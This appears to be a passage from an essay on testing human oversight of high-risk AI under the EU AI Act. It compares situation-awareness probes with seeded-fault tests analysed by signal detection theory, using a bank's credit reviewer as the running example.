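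As Dekker had warned, awareness became part of a legal duty, in this case for a man who did paperwork while supervising an automated system. But the court compared him with a reasonable fishing vessel operator, not with someone who knew where the other boat was, and it relied on something he was visibly doing. That is fairer than the cross-examination Dekker invented, though a credit reviewer who answers emails between files could still be found at fault.

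### De Winter's defence

Defenders of the concept can make a more modest claim. According to Dekker, the human factors researcher De Winter proposed in 2014 that concepts such as situation awareness are operational rather than representational. An operational concept is shorthand for a measuring procedure, so a reviewer's awareness is whatever the test measures, whereas a representational concept is supposed to stand for something real, in this case a state of her mind.

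Dekker calls this "an ethical cop-out". He points out that researchers themselves count losses of awareness as causes of incidents, and that one study compared how many occurred when the captain was flying and when the first officer was. Prosecutors and coroners then treat the loss as a fact about the accused. Dekker thinks the researchers who supplied the concept share responsibility for what others do with it, and he challenges its proponents to help defend practitioners accused of losing awareness.

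His answer shows why a regulator could not rely on the operational defence, though it does not refute De Winter, because people can misuse a sound concept. If a supervisory authority accepts the bank's average of 85 per cent as evidence of oversight, it assumes the number reflects what reviewers notice at their desks. Point (a) concerns monitoring the real system, so if the bank then answers sceptics by conceding that the number describes only performance on the test, it loses its evidence under that point unless it can also show that the score predicts performance on the real system.

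### Awareness as a property of the whole system

Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, agree with nearly all of Dekker's criticism but think it applies to Endsley's model, not to situation awareness as such. If awareness is in the operator's head, so is its loss, and the operator takes the blame. Their alternative is distributed situation awareness, a theory that Stanton, Stewart and colleagues had developed earlier in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*. The theory treats awareness as emerging from exchanges of information, or "transactions", among people, displays, documents and software.

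An analyst who uses the theory studies work as it happens. She picks out the concepts that people and equipment use, links them in a network, and works out who has access to which knowledge at each point. She does not interrupt anyone and, according to Salmon and colleagues, does not need to know what anyone is thinking.

Salmon and colleagues' main example is a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, in which a truck hit a passenger train and killed 11 passengers. The official investigators found no fault with the train, the road or the warning devices, and reported that the driver had failed to respond in time "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged the driver, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues found that earlier near misses had not been communicated across the rail system, that a risk assessment tool had understated the danger and so delayed full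 boom barriers, and that physical features hid the approaching train. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. They conclude that the system, not the driver, had lost awareness. *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* reaches a similar conclusion about the crash of Air France flight 447.

These findings explain much more than "he failed to look" does. They also suggest repairs, although Salmon and colleagues are oddly dismissive of the boom gates and extra warnings installed after the collision. The researchers call these measures an attempt to fix the driver, even though they also criticise the system for lacking boom barriers.

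An oversight rule built on this theory would require an inspector to trace information through the bank. For the failed payroll feed, she might start with this list:

| Information | Who or what has it first | Who needs it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system treats a blank income as zero | The provider's developers | The bank and its reviewers | Before first use |
| The payroll feed has stopped | The bank's database software | The reviewer and the database team | Before she decides the next file |
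| The rate of recommended declines has doubled | The system's log | The reviewer and the risk department | Within the hour |
| Applicants report that their income is wrong | The call centre | The reviewer and the provider | The same day |
| The recommendations look wrong | The reviewer | Whoever can repair the system | At once |

The inspector could disconnect the feed in a test copy and time how long the warning takes to reach the reviewer's screen. She could also trace where each of the last ten complaints about income data ended up. In the experience of Salmon and his colleagues, most failures of distributed awareness involve exchanges between human and non-human agents, so the link between the scoring system and the reviewer's screen is a sensible place to start.

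This kind of inspection suits Article 14's rules on interface tools and on the measures shared between provider and deployer. But paragraph 4 is about what particular people can understand and notice, so knowledge spread across the bank's database and its call centre would not be enough.

### What counts as passing information on

Endsley disagrees with the distributed theory because she insists that only people, not displays or documents, can have awareness. She thinks the theory confuses the sources of awareness with awareness itself, and treats awareness as sufficient as long as the information is somewhere in the system. Salmon and Plant (2022) have since moved further from her position by extending the theory to the situation awareness of advanced technologies, including automated vehicles.

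The theory is unfairly accused of requiring only that information exist somewhere in the system. Salmon and colleagues rewrote Dekker's cross-examination so that the doctor could reply that the drug history was somewhere in the system but never reached him, and they count that as a failure. Endsley's underlying point, that awareness is in a person's head, is harder to answer. The driver at Kerang checked the warning lights and did not perceive them to be flashing. Salmon and colleagues write that "the transaction wasn't achieved", but the investigators had found no fault with the warning devices, so the exchange failed because of the driver's perception, which was in his head.

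The inspector at the bank would face the same difficulty. If she counts a warning as passed on once it appears on the screen, a small grey notice that nobody reads will qualify. If she counts it only once the reviewer has understood it, she has to ask the reviewer, which is again something like a probe. Using the distributed theory, she can find that the information never reached the screen, which is often the real fault, but she still needs to check whether the person at the end of the chain took it in.

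Locating awareness in the organisation instead doesn't remove hindsight bias either. After the collision, anyone could see that the earlier near misses mattered. An investigator who faults the organisation for not passing on reports of them may be comparing what it knew then with what the investigator knows now, which is the comparison Dekker complains about.

### Who decides what the overseer ought to know

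Dekker's charge of hindsight only partly applies to probes, because the assessor sets the questions and answers before anything goes wrong. Probes could even protect the reviewer. If the bank's list of what she needs to know omits changes to the provider's model, she can say afterwards that nobody expected her to follow them. Dekker's doctor had no such list, so counsel could pick any fact in the patient's history.

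An operator's score on an awareness test in March shows at most that she could answer the test's questions then. If the real feed fails in June, nobody freezes her screen to question her, so the investigator still has to reconstruct what she knew at the time.

Someone also has to choose the questions, and everyone who might choose them has an interest in the choice. A provider that puts forty warnings in its instructions can later claim that the reviewer should have known all forty. The bank will prefer questions its staff can answer. The reviewers know best which facts they use, but they might leave out those they find tedious to check. A regulator is more neutral but has probably never done the reviewer's job. Whoever decides, the list becomes a standard for what a competent reviewer knows, and a court might well treat it as one.

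The Act leaves this choice open. Point (a) refers to the system's "relevant" capacities and limitations without specifying who decides which are relevant. It also covers "unexpected performance", which nobody can list completely in advance. Suppose an update makes the system misjudge part-time workers, a group it has never had trouble with before. The bank's experts did not write a question about them, and a reviewer with an excellent score may miss the change. Once complaints arrive, it will seem obvious that she should have been watching part-time workers.

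As a safeguard based on Pew's idea of attainable awareness, the bank could test each question on an experienced colleague before adopting it, giving the colleague the reviewer's screen and usual time per file. If the colleague also can't answer it, the bank should fix the screen or allow more time per file, and should not count a wrong answer against the reviewer.

Dekker would want the bank to start an inquiry when the credit reviewer gets a question wrong, even if the question was fair. In HindSight, he criticises the US Navy for concluding that a pilot who died in a mid-air collision in 2014 should have had more situational awareness, although it had recovered neither aircraft. He argues that investigators should instead find out what the person was trying to achieve and why it made sense to look where they looked. In the credit reviewer's case, the inquiry might lead to the manager who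 counts how many files she reviews per hour.

### Who has to act

The distributed theory spares the reviewer but leaves individual responsibility unclear. In the rewritten cross-examination, counsel responds to the doctor by calling the next fourteen witnesses together as "the system", including the designer, trainer, programmer and chief executive. Salmon and colleagues intend this as a better way to learn from a death, and it probably is. But a patient's family could reasonably ask which of the fourteen should have done something, and the theory by itself provides no way to decide.

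At the bank, the database team may know that the feed has stopped, the risk department may see declines rise, and the provider may know how the system treats blanks. Each could assume that another will deal with the problem. The Act, however, gives the power to override or stop the system to the particular people assigned to oversee it. Even its two-person rule for biometric matches requires each person to confirm the match separately.

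A rule could combine the two approaches by naming the person responsible for each item on the inspector's list. The head of the database team would answer for sending the warning, the provider for making the screen display it, and the reviewer for setting the scores aside once she had seen it. If the warning never left the database team, the bank could not blame the reviewer for accepting the recommendations.

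## The case for testing whether overseers catch failures

The bank can still send out wrong refusals even if a reviewer passes an awareness test and every warning reaches her screen on time. Some researchers therefore want regulators to look at results. On their view, oversight works if overseers catch the system's failures and so reduce harm, whatever is in their minds. Article 14 gives this view some support, because under its second paragraph the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly reads "effective" oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

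### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, another 14 stress that a person has discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can perform this oversight, and that most research suggests they can't.

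A bank can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "accept". Giving reviewers discretion makes their role more substantial, but people often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

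According to Green, policies that call for meaningful oversight require that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and does not depend on it. Article 14(4) contains much the same requirements. Green doubts that these requirements help. Some studies found that explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

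The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The judges' overrides are also hard to assess, since a judge may have reasons to detain someone that a risk score leaves out. These mixed results are a good reason to test each system with its own overseers, because a regulator can't infer from a child welfare study whether a credit reviewer will notice a failed income feed.

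Green also argues that oversight policies make weak systems look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then answer critics by promising that people will correct it. If the algorithm does harm, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. After police in Detroit arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and later the police chief blamed the investigators.

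Green wants the institution to first justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, then test the oversight in laboratory experiments. The experiments would start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and move on to the practitioners who would do the work. The institution could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that people can perform the intended oversight and that their decisions improve. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the written justification, and the institution would keep monitoring how staff use the system. Green wants everyone to assume that the oversight does not work "unless proven otherwise".

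He wrote this for government agencies. A private bank is unlikely to hold a public vote on its scoring system, but a supervisory authority could require the experiments. Similarly, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the Act's conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The piece argued that if a system showed biases that overseers could not prevent, nobody should deploy it in that form.

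Good results would not settle whether the bank should use the system. Green points out that even perfect overseers would only make an unjust algorithm run more accurately, and that their success would make the algorithm harder to object to. For example, if it is wrong to score applicants by postcode, it is still wrong when a reviewer catches every miscalculated score.

### What effective oversight consists of

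To test whether oversight is effective, a regulator needs to know what "effective" means. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that the overseer must meet:

- **Causal power.** She can change the system's operation or its effects. If another department routinely restored the recommendations that the credit reviewer overruled, she would have only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
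- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. She need not know everything.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. A person who is exhausted may lack this, and so may anyone whose job is so dull that a normal mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override may prefer to accept a recommendation she doubts.

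Situation awareness is part of epistemic access, so an awareness score is evidence about only one of the four conditions. A realistic test of whether the reviewer catches faults covers more of them. If she overrules a faulty recommendation for the right reason, she evidently knew enough, was paying attention and was willing to act, so these don't need to be measured separately. But a simulation can't show that the bank will respect her override in real life, so an inspector still has to check that.

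Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. They also define it by the overseer's situation, so a bank could try to prove it with documents showing that its reviewer has an override button, a training certificate and a reasonable workload. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This would be harder to prove with documents, because the bank would have to compare what happens to applicants with and without the reviewer.

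Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, she corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that she and the system together do better than either would alone. The credit reviewer's job is mainly error detection, but the bank presumably hopes for synergy, since it would gain little from a reviewer who reversed some wrongful refusals but wrongly refused as many other applicants.

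### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight depends on reliable error detection, and propose using signal detection theory to study how well people detect errors. Psychologists developed this theory to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. It separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she says "yes".

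A seeded-fault test provides the data. The bank plants known errors among the system's outputs and counts how many the reviewer catches, much like the forced errors in a Spanish guideline on the Act. Suppose she reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which the bank has made 100 faulty, for example by deleting the applicant's income before the system scored the file. Her results are as follows:

| | She flags it | She accepts it | Total |
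|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendation | 60 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound recommendation | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct acceptances) | 900 |

She is right in 915 cases out of 1,000, or 91.5 per cent. A colleague who accepts everything without reading it catches no failures and is still right in 900 cases, or 90 per cent.

Counting only the hits would mislead in the other direction, because a reviewer who flagged every file would catch all 100 faults. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing people only on items of one kind a surprisingly common mistake. The bank needs both the hit rate, here 60 per cent, and the false alarm rate, here 5 per cent (45 out of 900).

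In signal detection theory, each file gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty files look more suspicious on average, but some sound files look odd and some faulty ones look normal. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from each kind of file follow a bell curve, with the same spread for both. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The reviewer flags a file when her suspicion passes some threshold, and the criterion, c, is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the curves. The criterion is positive if she needs a lot of evidence to flag a file and negative if she flags files readily.

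Both numbers follow from the two rates. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.90

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70

A regulator can use d′ to judge how well the reviewer distinguishes faulty from sound recommendations with this screen, this training and this much time per file. A d′ of zero would mean that she flags faulty files no more often than sound ones. Her 1.90 is well above that, but she would still confuse many faulty and sound files however strict she tried to be. To catch 95 of the 100 faults with the same sensitivity, she would have to lower her threshold until she also flagged about 360 of the 900 sound recommendations. If the regulator wants more hits without that many false alarms, the bank has to improve the screen or the training,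 or allow more time per file.

Her c of 0.70 shows that she is reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a threshold at the midpoint, she would catch about 83 faults instead of 60, but raise about 154 false alarms instead of 45. c doesn't explain why she is reluctant. Her manager may count files per hour, or she may have learned that the system is usually right.

A positive c is not necessarily a fault either. In the test, one recommendation in ten is wrong. Suppose only one in a hundred is wrong in the real queue and her two rates stay the same. Among 1,000 real recommendations, she would catch six of the ten faulty ones, miss four and flag about 50 sound ones. If each flag reversed the recommendation, the bank would make about 54 wrong decisions with her oversight and only ten without it. Her work would then reduce harm only if missing a fault were more than about eight times as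 bad as reversing a sound recommendation.

In the test, the same reviewer reduces wrong decisions from 100 to 85. A bank could therefore report a real benefit in the test while its reviewer was adding mistakes in the live queue. The remedy is probably to send flagged files to a second person, which would add about 50 checks per thousand files. A regulator who saw only the hit rate would have no reason to require this second check.

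These figures assume two bell curves of equal width, an assumption that real data often violate. The bank could relax it by having the reviewer rate each file from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty", then plotting her hit rate against her false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends using the area under the resulting curve, which it describes as often more robust than d′ for practical purposes.

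### Why she missed the other forty

The test shows that the reviewer missed 40 faults. To decide what to do about them, the bank also needs to know what she saw and understood, and awareness probes are still useful for finding that out.

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and name three things that it requires: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Even then she may not intervene, because she lacks the authority, the time or the will. The bank could sort the 40 misses accordingly. The numbers here are invented, but each cause calls for a different repair:

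| Misses | What happened | How the bank finds out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The screen gave no sign of the missing income | Inspection of the screen | Change the display |
| 12 | The field was visibly empty, but she didn't notice | A level 1 question | Highlight the field or allow more time |
| 9 | She noticed, but thought the system ignored empty fields | A level 2 question | Train her on how the system treats them |
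| 5 | She knew the recommendation was wrong and accepted it | Correct answers followed by acceptance | Change her targets or her authority |

This breakdown also gives her a fairer hit rate. She caught 60 of the 86 visible faults, or about 70 per cent. The 14 faults that were not visible count against the provider or the bank.

The screen must also freeze after files she handled correctly, because if it froze only after she had missed a fault, she would soon learn that a freeze meant a mistake. The probe questions may also direct her attention to the income field, so the bank should take the hit rate from a run without freezes and use a separate run for the diagnosis. Awareness would then have a modest place in the rules, as a way to explain bad results rather than as proof of good ones. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's own report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, similarly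 includes situation awareness among the human factors that shape oversight, but lists detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among the measures for evaluating it.

### How many faults a test needs

A test with a hundred faults is enough to show that the reviewer is far from perfect. Allowing for chance, her true miss rate is probably between 31 and 50 per cent. It takes a surprisingly large test to show that a reviewer is very good.

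Suppose the regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 5 per cent of faults. A reviewer who missed exactly 5 per cent would catch *n* faults in a row with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. That probability first drops below 5 per cent at 59 faults, where it is about 0.048. The reviewer therefore has to catch all 59 faults in a 59-fault test. If the regulator decides beforehand to allow one miss, the test needs 93 faults.

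Many good reviewers would fail this test. Someone who misses only 2 per cent of faults, well within the limit, has about a 30 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row. The regulator can reduce this unfairness by allowing more misses in a longer test, at greater expense.

Testing with natural faults instead of planted ones is impractical. If 1 per cent of the system's outputs are faulty, the bank needs about 5,900 live cases to collect 59 faults, which would take one reviewer nearly 150 hours at forty files an hour. Someone else would also have to recheck all 5,900 files to find out which were faulty, and would have to be more reliable than the reviewer being tested. Planting faults removes the need for this recheck, because the bank knows where it put them. If the bank plants faults in one file in ten, it also needs only 590 files, or about 15 hours of review.

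The bank might spread the test over ten reviewers, each of whom sees about six faults. If the bank assigned the faults at random, the pooled results would support a claim about how well people generally do with this screen and training. They would hardly support a claim about any one reviewer, because someone who misses a fifth of all faults still has about a one in four chance of catching all six. The pooled results may be enough for Article 14, which mostly governs the product, but a bank that wants to certify individual staff has to run the full test on each person.

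Counting faults also treats them all as equally serious. A mistyped income affects one applicant, but a failed feed affects every applicant until somebody stops the system. A reviewer who misses the first two files after the feed fails and then halts the queue has prevented most of the harm, although her score shows two misses. For faults like a failed feed, the bank should record how many applicants receive a wrong decision before she steps in.

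### Faults without an agreed answer, and faults nobody foresaw

The bank can plant a missing income figure because everyone agrees that it is a fault, but it can't plant unfairness in the same way while people disagree about what counts as fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before applying signal detection theory to it. A reviewer with a different standard will then appear to raise false alarms.

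Awareness tests have the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer them. The bank can also test part of the matter without settling the dispute, by checking whether the reviewer's own errors fall evenly across groups of applicants. If 30 of her 45 false alarms were approvals for self-employed people who met all the bank's criteria, when such people made up a tenth of the files that were sound, she would be adding a bias of her own. Green similarly recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities.

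Some unfairness appears only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues assign it to what they call systemic oversight, in which developers or others look at aggregate results over days or weeks. A seeded-fault test could check this kind of oversight too. The bank would alter a month of data so that the system favoured one group, and see whether the risk department noticed.

Novel failures, such as the update that misjudges part-time workers, are a more serious problem, because the bank can't plant a fault that no one has thought of. Gaube and colleagues note that warning signs may also drift over time or appear only in aggregate. If the bank reuses the same faults each year, she may learn to look only for those.

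The bank can reduce this risk by planting types of fault that her training didn't mention, using incidents from other banks, and reporting results for each type separately. If she catches 90 per cent of the types she trained on and 30 per cent of the others, the lower figure is a better guide to how she would handle a surprise, though still an imperfect one. The bank should also have someone recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations, which can reveal faults that no test designer imagined. Awareness probes are also limited by what their designers imagine, though a question about why recommendations have changed may apply to more kinds of failure than any single planted fault.

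### Reviewers who know they are being tested

People may work differently when they know someone is checking. A reviewer in a test expects faults and finds one in every ten files, so she keeps looking. In her normal work, she may go all morning without finding any. Sterz and colleagues describe how people turn their attention elsewhere when a system usually works well, and grow careless when nothing bad follows. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms can shift over time. Laboratory results may therefore make the bank's oversight look better than it is, which is why Green wants monitoring to continue after adoption.

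To observe behaviour closer to normal, the bank can plant faults in the live queue without telling the reviewer which files contain them. It would have to intercept each planted file before a decision reached a customer, and it should tell staff that such files exist, since it would probably lose their trust by testing them secretly. It would also have to keep the faults rare. At one planted fault per hundred files, 59 faults again require 5,900 files, so this method reduces rechecking but not the reviewer's time.

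Staff who know that any file might contain a planted fault may stay more alert. This would make the test an unreliable measure of how they behave unobserved, but the extra alertness would benefit applicants for as long as the bank keeps planting faults. A regulator could therefore accept the results on condition that the bank continues the testing indefinitely.

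## How well awareness scores predict performance, and what that means for a pass mark

A reviewer needs about 15 hours to work through a test with 59 planted faults, and the bank has to give it to everyone it wants to certify. An awareness test with a few freezes might take an hour. If people who score well on awareness also catch more faults, the bank could use the shorter test instead, and the supervisory authority could set a pass mark for it. That depends on how closely awareness scores correlate with performance, and researchers have pooled several hundred results on the question.

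### The size of the correlation

Researchers usually express the link between awareness scores and performance as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. When r is zero, awareness scores don't help predict performance. When it is negative, people with higher scores tend to perform worse.

Bakdash and colleagues (2021), research psychologists at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten awareness measures. The average correlation was 0.26, which means that differences in awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance (0.26 squared). The plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, and the researchers could not explain most of that variation. A bank that writes a new test for credit reviewers therefore can't tell in advance whether the test will predict performance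 fairly well or not at all.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, the meta-analysis by Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), sounds more favourable because it calls the association with performance moderate. Only some of its 265 effect sizes concern performance, because others cover seven factors that may influence awareness. The two analyses may disagree less than their wording suggests. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, so one team could reasonably call 0.26 weak and another moderate. Yuan and her co-authors also found that awareness depended more on the type of task than on any other factor they examined, so results from cockpits may not apply to a credit desk.

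Part of the spread may come from mixing different kinds of performance. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves, but awareness declines and people become worse at taking over when the automation fails. The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation, but something similar could hold between reviewers. A reviewer who is quick to click "accept" clears many files but knows little about them, so awareness could correlate negatively with files per hour and positively with faults caught. An average over all kinds of performance might then understate how much awareness matters when the system fails.

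### Why Endsley's review gives a higher figure

Endsley's review, the source of SAGAT's sensitivity figures, reports an average correlation with performance of 0.46 across awareness measures. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, a critique that appeared before the review reached print, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the difference to how she selected results.

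Endsley reasoned that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. A pilot's knowledge of the weather, for example, may be unrelated to how smoothly she lands. In the review, Endsley therefore checked whether any awareness measure in a study predicted any performance measure. A paper got full marks if at least one correlation was statistically significant, half marks if the best one was nearly significant, and zero otherwise. Endsley calculated the average strength of the link from only the significant and nearly significant correlations.

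The typical paper in this group had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each has a 41 per cent chance of being significant, so the chance that at least one of the three is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent. Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, a paper that reported ten independent correlations would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one significant result.

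Averaging only the significant correlations also keeps the result at or above the cutoff for significance, however weak the true correlation is. With 24 participants, that cutoff is about 0.34 on the one-sided test the review used, and about 0.27 for a nearly significant correlation.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of the 46 papers, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even that may be too high. Fourteen papers tested another 139 associations but gave no usable figures for them, generally because the results were not significant.

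Endsley's point about relevance is still fair. A question about missing income ought to predict whether a reviewer catches missing income, but there is little reason to expect it to predict whether she spots a forged payslip. However, researchers have to match questions to outcomes before they see the results. Otherwise, they can dismiss any pairing that fails as irrelevant. Bakdash and colleagues add that the sensitivity figures rely on the same "at least one" counting method. They did not recalculate those figures, so their critique does not show how far SAGAT's 94 per cent would fall.

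### How consistent a single score is

A pass mark also requires a reliable test, one that gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 measurement tools but little evidence on the reliability of most of them. It recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but notes that the main evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. One of the 14 reviews looked for reliability evidence in five SAGAT studies and found it in two, where it was positive but of low quality. That review found no reliability evidence for real-time probes such as SPAM.

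One study of nursing students does give figures. It reported values of Cronbach's alpha between .373 and .723. Alpha measures how far people's answers to the different questions in a test go together, and researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum. It can be used to estimate the typical random error in one person's score:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − alpha)

The standard error of measurement is about 0.79 standard deviations at the lower alpha and 0.53 at the higher. Suppose the bank's test has a pass mark of 70 and its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then 7.9 or 5.3 points. A reviewer who would average 75 over many versions of the test would still fail a given version about 26 per cent of the time at the lower alpha, or 17 per cent at the higher. The standard error of the difference between two reviewers' scores is 11.2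 or 7.4 points, so a ten-point gap between them could easily arise by chance.

The bank could lengthen the test to raise alpha to 0.90, but it would need about three and a half times as many questions if alpha started at .723, and fifteen times as many if it started at .373. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three freezes with about 10 to 15 questions each, so a test that started at .373 would grow to 300 questions or more.

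SAGAT's supporters could object that alpha is the wrong standard because the questions deliberately cover different things. A reviewer who notices an empty field, for example, may not know what the system does with it. This is a good defence of the questions, but it weakens the case for adding up the answers, since a total of unrelated answers doesn't measure any one thing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* advises against combining scores across freezes or across Endsley's three levels, which is what an overall pass mark would do. Separate pass marks for each level would avoid this, but each would depend on fewer answers and so contain more error.

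Unreliable scores also make awareness look less important than it is, because random error weakens correlations. If the tests behind the average correlation of 0.26 were all as unreliable as an alpha of .373 implies, a test without random error would correlate with performance at about 0.43. Awareness may matter much more than the average suggests, but an authority setting a pass mark can only use scores that contain this error.

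### Measures that fit into a working day

The bank can't keep freezing its live queue, so it would probably prefer a measure that reviewers can complete during normal work. The easiest is a self-rating. Most studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between the Situation Awareness Rating Technique and probe scores, though a few found moderate ones. The ratings seem to reflect people's confidence and workload instead. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness higher. A reviewer who has missed the failed feed, but has had no complaints yet, would probably give herself a good rating.

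*Will You Be Aware?* (2025), an augmented reality study, presented 30 participants with two incidents each and classified their awareness as good or poor. Participants' ratings of their own awareness correlated with that classification at only 0.26. Researchers still use self-ratings alone. For example, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used them to measure the awareness of 18 people monitoring hazards for ground and aerial vehicles.

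Observer ratings are also easy to carry out, but observers tend to agree less about awareness than about other skills such as communication, presumably because they can't see awareness. They have particularly little behavior to judge when someone is reading files alone at a desk.

Eye tracking can run continuously without interrupting the operator, but it measures only level 1 awareness, perception. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that compared bodily signals with direct awareness scores. Ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant, and in four of those at least one eye-tracking measure correlated significantly with the score. Results were mixed for heart activity and consistently positive for brain activity, but there were too few studies of brain activity for a firm conclusion.

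Sensors also have to work on people whose data the developers have never seen. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, which used data from 31 people on a piloting task, shows how hard it is to predict the awareness of someone whose data was not used to build the model. A bank might therefore have to calibrate the sensors for each reviewer against a series of probe scores, which would make them much less convenient. The measures that are easiest to use at work therefore have the weakest evidence.

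### What a pass mark would do

Suppose the authority passes every reviewer whose awareness score is above the median, and suppose a good reviewer is one who is above the median at catching faults. If scores and performance are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and are related in a straight line, the chance that a reviewer who passes is a good one is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

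The formula comes from plotting each reviewer's score against her performance and transforming the plot so that the cloud of points becomes circular. Reviewers who pass and are good then fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of 2π for the full circle. Half of all reviewers pass, so dividing the wedge's share of the circle by one half gives the formula. With no correlation, 50 per cent of those who pass are good, the same as if a coin toss decided who passed.

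An authority would probably care more about keeping out the worst reviewers than about the median. The last column of the table therefore shows how many of the 100 worst performers would fail the test, assuming that 1,000 reviewers take it and the 200 with the lowest scores fail.

| Correlation | Chance that someone who passes at the median is a good reviewer | Worst 100 performers who fail when the lowest-scoring 200 fail |
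|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 45% | 13 |
| 0 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.26 | 58% | 35 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 60 |

At the average correlation, 65 of the 100 worst reviewers would be certified, and 165 of the 200 people who failed would not be among the worst 100. Even at a correlation of 0.60, the top of the plausible range, 40 of the worst 100 would be certified.

A bank would need a lot of evidence to claim that its own test's correlation with performance is close to 0.60. If it tested 24 reviewers and found a correlation of exactly 0.60, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.81. Raising the lower end to 0.50 would take about 200 reviewers, all of whom would also have to sit the long test with planted faults, since the bank has no other good measure of their performance. Several banks that use the same scoring system could share the work, but they might have to repeat it whenever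 the provider changed the screen or the model.

Employers often use tests that correlate modestly with performance to choose between applicants, and this can be sensible. If the bank assigned only the higher-scoring half of its staff to oversight, a correlation of 0.26 would put their average performance about a fifth of a standard deviation above that of the whole staff. But the authority would be accepting a certificate as evidence that the particular reviewer who holds it will notice a failed feed, and 58 per cent instead of 50 is very little evidence of that.

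### Comparing two screens

The same test may still be good enough to compare two versions of the reviewer's screen, because random errors partly cancel out in group averages. If 20 reviewers use each version and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 3.2 points. A 10-point gap between the averages is then more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The same gap between two individuals is less than one standard error at the lower alpha.

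*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* compared three ways of displaying information about a car's automated driving and found clear differences in SAGAT accuracy. Display type accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation that wasn't due to other factors in the experiment. The displays differed significantly in the easier and harder scenarios, but not in those of medium complexity. A provider that tested its credit screen at only one level of difficulty could therefore miss a real advantage of one design over another.

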